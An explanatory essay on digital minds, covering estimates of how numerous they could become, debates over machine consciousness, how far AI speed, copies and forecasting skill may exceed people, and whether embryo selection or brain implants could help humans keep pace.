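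Caviola and Saad also asked how fast digital minds' combined capacity to benefit or suffer would grow. Respondents had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median answers were one year to match the capacity of 1,000 humans, two years to match a million, five to match a billion and ten to match a trillion. Some expected much slower growth, so the mean time to match a billion humans was 89 years, even without the people who answered "never".

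Respondents who expected rapid growth pointed out that training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so the company that created the first digital mind would already have the chips to run many copies. This is plausible for a billion minds, which at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each would take about 3% of the computing power in Shiller's moderate case for 2045. A trillion would take about 30 times all the computing power projected for 2050, so the ten-year forecast requires much faster growth in chips, more efficient minds, or minds that can each benefit or suffer far more than a person can.

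The five-year figure applies only if a digital mind exists by 2040. Someone who gave that a 40% chance, and then gave digital minds an even chance of matching a billion humans within five years, would put the chance of both at about 20%.

There might also be less demand for conscious AI than for intelligent AI. *Digital Minds*, a research agenda, raises the possibility that designs that produce consciousness have little or no commercial value. But some prominent AI researchers are trying to improve their systems by adding features that scientists associate with consciousness, such as a global workspace, which shares information among the parts of a system. If such a design became common, companies could create conscious systems without meaning to.

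### Minds in space

The largest estimates of the number of digital minds concern the far future. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) calculates how many lives humanity loses by delaying the settlement of space. Bostrom assumed that an advanced civilization could use one star's energy to run 10⁴² operations a second, and that a human mind needs 10¹⁷. Each star could then support 10²⁵ digital minds, and the 10¹³ stars in our local supercluster of galaxies could support 10³⁸. The supercluster would hold only 10²³ biological people, at ten billion per star. Bostrom argued that someone who wants to maximize total welfare should still put reducing extinction risk ahead of speed, because cutting that risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

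Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, estimated how many lives there could be if humanity stayed on Earth or spread to different parts of the universe. He assumed that digital persons would get 1% of the available sunlight and that each would run on about 20 watts, about as much as a human brain uses. On Earth, that would be enough for about 140 trillion digital persons at a time, though he appears to have used 12 watts for this figure, since 20 would give about 86 trillion. He then multiplied each population by how long he expected civilization to last.

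| Where humanity lives | Biological lives | Digital lives |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10²⁷ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 10⁴⁵ |
| All reachable galaxies | 10⁴⁵ | 10⁵⁴ |

Digital minds would outnumber people almost entirely because each would use so little energy. If all the sunlight that reaches Earth were divided among 11 billion people, the population Newberry assumes, each would get about 16 megawatts, nearly a million times what a digital person would need. Digital minds could outnumber people even if computers never became as efficient as brains. At the 1,100 watts per H100-equivalent that OpenAI's data centers used in 2025, 1% of Earth's sunlight would run about 1.6 trillion minds at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each. That 1% is about 500 times the power that the world's power stations now generate.

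Newberry's biological totals for the Milky Way and beyond are too low by his own method. If each star could support as many people as the Sun, the Milky Way could support at least 10³⁰ people at a time, but he used 10²⁵. With this corrected, digital lives would outnumber biological ones in the last two rows by about ten thousand to one instead of a billion to one.

His overall estimate, which weights each outcome by its probability, is 10³⁰ future lives, most of them digital. This is oddly low by his own figures, since even a one-in-a-trillion chance of a digital civilization across the Milky Way would add 10³³ lives. He also describes a skeptical reader who puts the chance of settling the Solar System at one in 10,000, rules out going farther, and expects digital persons to get a trillionth of humanity's resources. He reports 10²⁸ lives for this reader, but these inputs give about 10²³,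 of which only about 0.1% would be digital. Whether most future lives are digital therefore depends on how much of its resources a civilization gives to digital minds.

Space travel is another reason to expect digital minds to outnumber biological ones far from Earth. Newberry notes that digital persons would make settlement simpler, just as missions without crews are simpler now. Digital persons would need no air, food or water. At Voyager 1's speed of about 17 kilometers a second, a ship would take some 75,000 years to reach the nearest star. Digital passengers could stay switched off on the way, or travel by radio in a little over four years if a suitable computer were already there. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, argues in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* that digital people could be key to moving from an Earth-bound civilization to one that spans the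 galaxy.

This argument is stronger for machines in general than for digital minds. Voyager works without having experiences, and a civilization could fill a galaxy with unconscious factories and telescopes. Newberry's digital totals also require somebody to want digital people to live there.

According to the doomsday argument, such enormous populations are unlikely. About 100 billion people have been born so far. If there will eventually be 10³⁰, a randomly chosen person would have a one in ten million trillion chance of being among the first 100 billion, as we are. Newberry replies that philosophers remain divided over this kind of reasoning. On one rival view, people should reason as if they had been picked from everyone who might have existed. A future with more people then gives each possible person a better chance of existing, which exactly cancels the doomsday effect.

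### Artificial but not digital

Even if the argument from numbers is right that digital minds would outnumber people, they might not outnumber every other kind of mind. Vinding argues in *Does digital or "traditional" sentience dominate in expectation?* that it is overconfident to expect either digital minds or biological ones like today's to form the majority of future sentient beings. He thinks most could be artificial but not digital, running on engineered brain tissue, hardware that imitates neurons, or types of quantum computer that nobody has invented yet.

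"In expectation" means on average across all possible futures, weighted by how likely they are. This makes Vinding's objection weaker against biology. In Newberry's Solar System scenario, about 5,000 digital persons could live at any time for every biological one. Someone who thought there was only a 1% chance that digital consciousness is possible would still expect, on average, about 50 digital persons for every biological one, while being 99% sure that there would be none.

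Artificial minds that aren't digital could be just as numerous. Newberry's figure of 20 watts comes from the brain, so a brain-like device in a box might use no more energy than a digital mind and be just as easy to send to another star. Digital minds would be easier to copy, though, because engineers can reproduce software exactly, whereas each piece of brain tissue or analog hardware is slightly different. That advantage matters only if the copies can be conscious.

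Vinding cites an argument by the philosopher David Pearce that a digital computer can't be a unified mind. His reasoning is that the computer's bits are separate, so they could at most be tiny specks of experience. Neurons are also separate cells, however, so Pearce's argument depends on some further physical process that unifies neurons and is missing from chips.

### Whether a computer can be conscious

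The more widely discussed case against digital consciousness comes from the neuroscientist Anil Seth. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he argues that consciousness depends on being a living organism, a view he calls biological naturalism. Many supporters of digital minds are instead computational functionalists, who think the right computation would be conscious on any hardware. Seth considers conscious AI unlikely on the current path, but more plausible if machines become more like brains or living things.

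One reason to think life matters for consciousness is that neurons do more than process signals. O'Connor, in *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, explains that some neurons interact with metabolism, the chemistry that keeps cells alive, so a complete simulation of a brain would have to simulate metabolism too. Just as a simulated hurricane doesn't make anyone wet, simulating metabolism wouldn't make the computer alive.

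A commenter on *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* replied that a simulated calculator really does add. The reply is sound for anything that is itself a computation, but the dispute is about whether consciousness is a computation. Another participant agreed with the example but had not seen a compelling argument that consciousness is like adding.

A stronger objection to Seth's view is a thought experiment about gradual replacement, which respondents to Caviola and Saad's survey also raised. Suppose surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that send exactly the same signals. She goes on talking, remembering and saying that coffee smells good. If only living tissue can be conscious, her experience must fade or vanish at some point, although she never notices and would sincerely deny it. This seems hard to believe, but the objection works only if a nonliving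 part can send all the right signals. Such a part might be impossible to build if a neuron's signals depend on its metabolism.

Some of Seth's critics accept much of his position. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes the biological approach but thinks Seth relies too much on predictive processing, the theory that the brain works mainly by predicting its inputs and correcting its errors. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things, in which case engineers could build them into a machine that isn't alive. *Diverse Intelligence* goes further and argues that anyone is very unlikely to set convincing limits on which materials could support consciousness, because very simple systems and hybrids of living and engineered parts have surprising abilities.

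These replies show that nobody has ruled out conscious machines, but they don't show that a language model could be conscious. Nobody has a test for consciousness that both sides accept, and a model trained on human writing can describe feelings whether or not it has any. The survey's median estimate of 90% that conscious machines are possible in principle therefore looks high, especially since most of the reasons respondents gave depend on the assumption that how a brain functions is what matters for consciousness.

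If Seth is right, digital systems could do 99% of the world's thinking without experiencing anything. Vinding doubts that such systems could outdo people at everything. He argues that a system that had never felt anything could not understand why suffering matters, which is part of being wise, or report what a state of mind is like, which is part of studying the mind. His argument still leaves mathematics, engineering and most paid work open to unconscious machines, which could also learn a lot about suffering from what people say about it.

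If Seth is right, conscious machines might also multiply more slowly. According to *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, he is open to consciousness in AI that is "in some relevant sense alive". If being alive in that sense tied a machine's knowledge to its own body, as in Hinton's mortal computation, engineers could not copy its mind in minutes. Each new machine might have to grow or learn for itself, and the survey's forecast of a billion within five years would be much harder to believe.

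## How far single AI systems may outthink people

A machine could outthink a person without being conscious. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes three ways this could happen. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence combines a large number of smaller minds. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 5*, a quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice, even if it is no faster than they are. On many tasks, today's AI systems are already far ahead of people in speed and numbers. Their lead in quality is harder to measure, and some tasks leave little room to outdo people in quality.

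### A million copies at fifty times human speed

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people at every kind of research within three years. In *Compute Forecast*, which covers the hardware behind the scenario, Dean (2025) estimated that by the end of 2027 the leading AI company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent model, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person.

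At that speed, a year of thought takes about a week, and a 40-year career of full-time work takes a little over two months. The outside world would be very slow by comparison. During a ten-minute phone call with a customer, the system would have time for as much thinking as a person can do in an eight-hour day.

The factor of 50 compares 500 words a second for the AI with an implied 10 for a person. People speak only two or three words a second, so 10 is a high estimate. But a lot of human thought doesn't use words, and a model may need far more words than a person to solve the same problem. If it needs ten times as many, its lead shrinks from 50-fold to fivefold.

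A company also has to choose between more copies and faster ones. One reading of the model's weights from memory can serve hundreds of copies, but the chip must also store and read each copy's record of the text so far. Dean gives an example with 1,000 chips of a kind he expected in 2027 and a model with 10 trillion weights. If each chip runs 440 copies, the company gets 440,000 copies in total. Each chip must read 16 terabytes to write one token for every copy it runs, and it can read 720 terabytes a second, so each copy writes 45 tokens a second. If ten chips work together on only ten copies, the company gets 1,000 copies that each write 1,350 tokens a second. Each copy is 30 times as fast, but total output falls to about a fifteenth.

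Dean's headline figure is higher than his table supports. For the last quarter of 2027, the table lists 600,000 copies running at 430 tokens a second. That is about 32 times human speed by his measure, and less than half the total thought implied by the headline figure. The table's numbers may be lower because they are averages over the quarter.

In August 2026 OpenAI began a limited preview of a service that runs its GPT-5.6 Sol model at up to 750 tokens a second, according to OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026). That is about 560 words a second, already more than Dean expected at the end of 2027. It is also up to 14 times the model's standard speed, which is itself roughly four times human pace on Dean's scale.

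The number of copies looks achievable too. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI could run about 7 million digital workers, based on how many tokens a human worker reads, thinks and writes in a day. That estimate covers only the tasks AI could already do. Dean forecast that the world would have AI chips equivalent to 18 million H100s at the end of 2025, and Epoch's count was about 20 million.

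In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They mean a system that a company would rather use alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the speedup due to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI by itself has made progress 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of the 2025 scenario.

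This forecast relies heavily on one uncertain number. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of the forecasters' own model put the chance of a 1.7-fold speedup by November below 4%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. He finds that the length of task AI completes 80% of the time at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the scenario projected.

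Lifland and colleagues give only a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Dean's million copies were supposed to be even more capable, so the full 2025 forecast has about an even chance at best on the forecasters' own numbers. Its figures for speed and copies, however, will probably prove right or too low.

### What more copies add

A collective superintelligence is especially good at jobs that divide into parts. Adding members or organizing them better can improve it. Companies are the closest existing example. An aircraft maker can design an airliner that no single engineer could. But AISafety.info calls corporations superintelligent only in a limited sense, because Bostrom reserves the term for systems much more powerful than any current human group.

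Copies help much less when they all work on the same judgment. Suppose that n copies estimate tomorrow's demand for electricity, each with a typical error of s, and that the errors of any two copies have a correlation of r. The typical error of their average is

s × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

If copies of a model make unrelated errors, averaging the answers of 100 copies cuts the error to a tenth of a single copy's. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, averaging ten copies cuts the error by 26%, and averaging a million cuts it by 29%. Copies tend to share blind spots, so a company that wants a better answer may gain more from a second, different model than from a million more copies of the first.

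A group of AI systems also needs good members to perform well. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs contests between AI forecasters and a team of ten human professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the ten best bots combined finished 0.26 points a question behind the professionals, while all 274 bots combined finished 12.08 points behind.

### From the village idiot to Einstein

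The case that AI could think much better than people starts from how alike human brains are. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued that a village idiot and Einstein are almost the same point on a scale of all possible minds, though people picture them at opposite ends of the intelligence scale. Their brains have the same design, nearly the same size and the same slow cells. A chimpanzee's brain has most of the same parts and is about a third as big, but no chimpanzee can follow a proof. If that difference in brains matters so much, a mind with a thousand times the hardware or a better design might be much further above Einstein than Einstein was above everyone else.

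Bostrom argues from evolution that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization" (quoted on organism.earth). Our ancestors got smarter slowly, and civilization began as soon as one species was smart enough to start it, so there is no reason to expect that species to be anywhere near the limit of intelligence.

For practical purposes, a person can't do what a large AI model does, even if better thinking is only faster thinking. Someone with enough paper could carry out every step of any computer program by hand, and so could in principle solve any problem a machine can. But a model with a trillion weights needs about two trillion operations per token. At one operation every ten seconds, without sleep, a person would take more than 600,000 years to produce the first token, and would have no idea what it meant.

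A better objection is that similar brains can produce very different work. Einstein's brain may have been nearly identical to his neighbor's, but the neighbor would not have discovered general relativity in a thousand years. Computers took decades to go from beating novices at chess to beating the world champion, which suggests that the human range isn't tiny on every scale. Kelly's squirrel, which remembers thousands of acorns, is still a problem for ranking all minds on a single scale. Yudkowsky and Bostrom make a good case that human intelligence is far from the maximum, but they don't show how much better a smarter mind's work would be, which depends on the task.

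### What a measured gap means

Chess players can measure a gap in ability without agreeing on what intelligence is, because they need only the results of games. In the Elo system, whose formula gave the novice about one point in 18,000 games against the grandmaster, players rated 400 and 800 points below their opponents have expected scores of:

1 / (1 + 10^(400/400)) = 1/11, or about 9%

1 / (1 + 10^(800/400)) = 1/101, or about 1%

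A draw counts as half a point, so a chess player rated 400 points below an opponent might draw 18 games out of 100 and lose the other 82. Each further 400 rating points makes the weaker player's odds ten times worse. A player rated 800 points above the world champion would beat the champion about as reliably as the champion beats a strong club player. The best chess programs are rated roughly that far above the champion, although their ratings come mostly from playing one another.

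How far a machine can outplay a person depends on the game. Any careful adult can force a draw at tic-tac-toe, so unless she made a mistake, even a perfect machine would score only 50% against her, and the two would have the same rating.

### What the tests show so far

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) presented a test of very hard questions from many academic fields, on which the best model at the time scored 8%. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% using tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. If each question counts as a chess opponent, a score of 8% puts a model about 420 Elo points below the questions and 74.2% puts it about 180 above them, a gain of some 600 points in under two years.

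That figure is rough. Phan and colleagues had removed questions that leading models could already answer, which kept the early scores low, and the tools may account for some of the later gain. The exam also covers more subjects than anyone studies, so hardly anyone could get near 74%, but a specialist might still beat the model in her own field.

The 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, allows a more direct comparison. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, said their AI systems had scored 100%, AFP reported in July. Only 7 of the 666 human contestants did so, or about 1%, according to NDTV. But a perfect score can't show how far ahead of those seven students a system is. Research has no maximum score, and there AI has gone further than any person had. The most famous example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician at Anthropic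 found with Claude in November 2026.

Models of the same generation can be bad at detecting when they lack the right answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, found in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. If the model got 60 questions out of 100 right, it would give wrong answers to about 24 of the other 40 and decline to answer 16, so more than a quarter of the answers it gave would be wrong. Guessing this often isn't inevitable, since Google's Gemini 4 Argon guessed on only 4% of such questions in the firm's October tests.

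One weak ability can outweigh many strong ones. Suppose that a job has ten steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A person who gets each step right 90% of the time finishes 35% of these jobs. A system that gets nine steps right 99% of the time, but the tenth only 20% of the time, finishes 18%. If the system does the nine steps and the person does the tenth, they finish 82%, more than four times what the system finishes alone. The person's advantage would disappear if the developers fixed the system's weak step.

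### Problems that more thought can't solve

Weather forecasts become random about 15 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, because the atmosphere is chaotic and small errors in measuring today's weather keep growing. If an error doubles every day and a half, it becomes about a thousand times as large in 15 days. To forecast 30 days ahead as accurately as 15, forecasters would then need measurements about a thousand times as accurate. Thinking harder about the existing measurements would not provide that accuracy. In the real atmosphere, the smallest disturbances grow fastest, so even perfect instruments a mile apart would extend forecasts by less than this calculation suggests.

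Other problems, such as guessing a random password, are hard because they have no pattern for intelligence to exploit. A random password of 20 characters, drawn from the 95 on a standard keyboard, is one of about 4 × 10³⁹ possibilities. If every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 could try one password per operation, checking them all would take nearly six billion years. A thousand times as many chips could handle only one or two more characters in the same time. Limits of this kind apply only to the problem as stated, since a clever attacker might skip the guessing and trick the owner into revealing the password.

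Experiments can be a bottleneck even when intelligence makes them much more efficient. If one of 1,000 water samples contains a poison, a technician who tests them one at a time will need about 500 tests on average. A cleverer technician mixes half the samples and tests the mixture, then repeats this with whichever half contains the poison, and finds it in ten tests. A superintelligence could not reliably do it in fewer, because each yes-or-no result can at best halve the possibilities. If each test takes a day and the tests have to follow one another, finding the poison takes ten days.

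The need to run experiments also limits how fast AI research can go. Dean expected that in late 2027 the leading company would spend 35% of its computing power on experiments, nearly six times as much as on running the AI researchers that design them. Running more AI researchers would have left too little computing power to test their ideas. If half of a project's time goes to waiting for results, then by Amdahl's law, thinking 50 times as fast only about halves the project's length.

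### Forecasting as a test

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think skilled people already perform close to the ceiling on many real tasks. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes their prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They expect this because of "irreducible error", the part of an outcome that is random as far as anyone can tell in advance.

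A common way to score forecasts shows how such a ceiling would work. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. If the true chance is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

For an event with a true chance of 70%, a perfect forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.21, and someone who says 60% expects 0.22. Nearly all of the second forecaster's error comes from chance, which no forecaster can remove, so the perfect forecaster can do only slightly better.

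AI forecasters have caught up quickly. In the Metaculus contests, a score of zero would mean the top bots and the human professionals did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

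The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from luck. Wilson found that four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. In a separate contest, the summer Metaculus Cup, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in September 2026. In July, forecasters on the platform had put the chance of a bot winning at 15%. But the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from 2024. The objection is fair, and the institute says its method of comparing forecasts from different years gets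 less reliable over time. The Metaculus results don't have this weakness, because people and bots answered the same questions in the same season.

So far, AI has matched the best people but has not clearly passed them, as Kapoor and Narayanan would predict. Dominus (2026) offers further support for a ceiling. None of the 527 forecasters tested on ForecastBench by August, human or AI, reliably beat the market prices they had received with the questions. Those prices already combine what many traders know, so forecasters may have little to add.

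Matching people could be a step toward passing them, though, and the bots drew level only in 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten, they will be well ahead by mid-2027 if the trend continues, and two years should settle the matter. The contests also mostly cover short-range questions. The Metaculus Cup looks about four months ahead, and a forecaster at the AI company Mantic told Hindustan Times that human judgment still has an edge on questions that span years. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI about a year ago on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market, it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

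The best evidence against a ceiling comes from forecasts of AI itself. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a list of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. The Riemann hypothesis was on that list. A single miss proves little, because events with a 5% chance do happen. But these forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and chance should produce errors in both directions. At least on this subject, better forecasts were probably possible.

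Even if AI never gets much better than the best human forecasters, it will still be far faster and cheaper. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while the AI company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A developer at a rival company, Preseen, used AI to turn $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. An AI can search hundreds of markets a week for mistaken prices, each worth a few thousand dollars at most, while a person would need several hours per market. The developer told Astral Codex Ten that he could not repeat his result because his AI had already used up the easiest opportunities and other people's AIs were now competing for the rest.

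## Whether enhancement, brain implants or emulation could keep humans level

People could try to keep pace with machines by having smarter children, connecting brains to computers or copying brains into software. Genetic selection is already possible, but it adds only a few IQ points and each round takes a generation. Implants help paralyzed people communicate, though a faster connection probably wouldn't make anyone think much faster. Emulated people could run as fast and be copied as easily as other digital systems, but only because they would be digital themselves.

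### Choosing smarter children

In IVF, doctors fertilize several eggs outside the body and can test a few cells from each embryo before choosing one to implant. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to predict a trait such as height or IQ. Parents who want a smarter child can pick the embryo with the highest score for IQ.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2014 how much this could achieve. They assumed that IQ varies among one couple's embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, half that of the general population. Choosing the best of ten embryos would then add 11.5 points on average, compared with choosing at random, as *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) reports. The calculation is

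gain = s × r × m

Here s is the standard deviation among the embryos, r is the accuracy of the genetic prediction on a scale from 0 to 1, and m is how many standard deviations the best embryo typically lies above the average. For ten embryos m is 1.54, so a perfect prediction gives 7.5 × 1 × 1.54, or 11.5 points.

Real predictions are far from perfect. *How to Make Superbabies*, an essay in favor of genetic enhancement, gives gains a little over half as large.

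| Embryos | IQ gain on Shulman and Bostrom's assumptions | IQ gain in *How to Make Superbabies* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 2 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 6 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 10.5 |
| 200 | 20.6 | 11.5 |

The skeptical *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* also estimates a gain of 6 points from ten embryos, and notes that one person's IQ score differs by an average of 8 points between two tests a month apart. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, calculated that the best polygenic score available in 2016 would add about 3 points with ten embryos. After allowing for embryos that fail to survive freezing, implantation or pregnancy, he expected real patients to gain less than one point. Polygenic scores have improved since, but a typical patient has only about five embryos. Producing more helps little, since doubling the gain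 from ten embryos would take nearly 600.

A small average gain can still make very high IQs much more common. If everyone gained 6 points and the spread stayed the same, there would be about three and a half times as many people with IQs above 145. But Branwen doubts that more than a tenth of Americans would ever go through IVF for this, and if a tenth did, the average child would gain 0.6 points. Ordinary social change has done much more, raising average test scores by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century, according to *SRG 4*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

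The delay is a bigger problem than the size of the gain. A child conceived today would finish a doctorate in the early 2050s. By then, the world's stock of AI chips would be about 25,000 times as large, even if it grew only 50% a year.

### How far genes could go

Shulman and Bostrom also considered iterated embryo selection, in which a laboratory would pick the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine those into new embryos and repeat. If each round took six months, ten generations would take five years. Bostrom thinks genetic technologies might eventually produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived.

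Nobody can yet do this with human cells. The main obstacle is making eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells, according to *Iterated embryo selection*. Branwen guessed that the first optimized embryos could cost between $1 million and $100 million. Avoiding inbreeding would also require many donors, so the children might be only distantly related to the parents who raised them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Shulman had worked, suggested in its *New Paper* (2013) that iterated embryo selection might be the only method besides emulation that could raise human intelligence enough to change how well the arrival of advanced AI goes. It wasn't sure the change would be for the better, because smarter people might build dangerous AI sooner.

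The physicist Stephen Hsu argues that much larger gains are possible in Nautilus' *Don't Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them*. Thousands of genetic variants each affect intelligence slightly, and he estimates that improving all of them at once could add about 100 standard deviations, for an IQ of over 1,000. The arithmetic is similar to that of coin flips. Someone who flips 10,000 coins will usually get between 4,900 and 5,100 heads, because the standard deviation is 50. Getting 10,000 heads would be 100 standard deviations above average, which never happens by chance but could be done by turning over every coin that landed tails.

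The arithmetic is fine, but it assumes that the effects keep adding up far beyond the range seen in living people. Variants that each help a little might together produce a brain that overheats, or a head too large to be born. An IQ of 1,000 is also hard to interpret, because IQ measures where someone ranks among other people, and no one has a score near that. I take Hsu's figure as evidence for the weaker claim that the human range is far from the biological limit, which is probably true. Editing enough genes to test it is a long way off. Branwen found that editing didn't yet scale beyond a few changes per embryo, and researchers mostly don't know which variants cause a difference and which merely occur alongside the ones that do.

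Hsu's timing has held up less well than his genetics. He cited a poll in which experts expected human-level AI around 2050, and he thought genetic engineering of intelligence would have begun by then. Smarter people would then build better machines, which would in turn help to improve human DNA. This loop depends on AI developing slowly enough for the engineered children to grow up first, but AI is already proving theorems that no person had managed to prove.

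The philosopher David Pearce describes a more radical version, in which people repeatedly rewrite their own genes and each improvement makes them better at the next. His *Humans and Intelligent Machines* (2020) contrasts the "fusion" of people and computers with the "replacement" of people by them. Like Vinding, he doubts that a machine without experiences could outdo people at everything. But his biological version of I. J. Good's intelligence explosion would be slow. If each round of improvement has to wait for a child to grow up, four rounds take about a century, while AI companies release new models every few months. Editing adults would be quicker, but their brains have already developed.

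### Merging with machines

Brain implants would not require waiting for a new generation to grow up. Musk told Axios in 2018 that the long-term aim of Neuralink, his brain implant company, was a "symbiosis" with AI, and that this was probably about a decade away. He wanted to keep governments and large corporations from monopolizing digital intelligence. He thinks phones and computers are already an extra layer of the mind, but that using our fingers to communicate with them is too slow. Kurzweil also expects implants to let people merge their minds with AI.

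This plan assumes that thought is fast and that the body holds it back. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, argue that thought itself is slow. They measured how much information people's choices carry, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. An expert typist types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so

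2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

People process information slowly even when they hardly move, so slow fingers don't explain the result. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube before they cover their eyes and solve it. A record holder took in one of about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits a second. A champion at memorizing shuffled cards managed about 18 bits a second, and professional StarCraft players about 10. Some activities in Zheng and Meister's survey are faster, including speech at 39 and reading at up to 45, so "tens of bits" would be a safer summary than ten. The eyes can take in far more, about a billion bits a second.

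If a person can make only about ten bits' worth of choices a second, a wider cable won't carry more of them. Zheng and Meister call the contrary belief "the Musk illusion" and say Musk could communicate with his computer just as well by telephone. The same calculation shows how far behind people already are. A copy of GPT-5.6 Sol writing 560 words a second produces about 2,800 bits a second, 280 times the typist's rate. (Neither figure measures how good the writing is.)

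One reply is that the measure leaves out most of what a brain does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and catch themselves when they trip would give a far higher rate. But he called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

Speed isn't the only reason to want a good connection between brain and computer. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle imagines a carnival game in which a player shoots a basketball into the left hoop after seeing a picture of a cat and the right hoop after seeing a dog. Each picture calls for a one-bit decision. A paralyzed player could send that bit to a robot and score just as well, but would miss nearly everything that makes the game fun. Angle runs Paradromics, which makes high-capacity implants, so he has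 a commercial interest in this argument. His example is still a good reason to build implants for people who have lost their sight or movement, but it gives no reason to expect healthy people to keep up with AI.

Musk's plan could still work if people have a faster stream of inner thought that no experiment has captured, since every measurement so far has relied on a body. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, leaves this open but expects diminishing returns. Mammal brains differ several-thousandfold in volume, yet their main rhythms have similar frequencies, perhaps because brains evolved to control muscles that work at similar speeds. If so, the brain's timing may set the pace of thought. An implant also picks up words that the user considered and rejected, so the user has to take time to confirm which ones to send.

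### What implants can do now

Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes and collects about 200 million bits of raw data a second. The company reported in 2024 that its first patient, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralyzed below the shoulders, could use it to control a cursor at about 8 bits a second. That is life-changing for him, and about as good as using a mouse by hand. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reported 5 to 6 bits a second for people using a mouse, on a somewhat different test, and less than half a bit a second for people using an interface that needs no surgery.

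Implants that decode speech had reached 62 words a minute by 2023, half the typist's speed. Newer systems can also reconstruct some of the meaning of sentences people only imagine. But these systems are still experimental medical devices. Neuralink said in January 2026 that it had 21 people in its trials, a small number given that Musk had hoped the technology would merge humanity with AI by about 2028.

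More channels may not be what patients need most. *From a surgeon's stroke to a third hemisphere* criticizes the field's focus on bandwidth and describes a retired surgeon who, after a stroke, wants to talk easily with his family again. He doesn't want to go back to dictating operation notes, though he cheerfully agreed when researchers asked about superhuman abilities.

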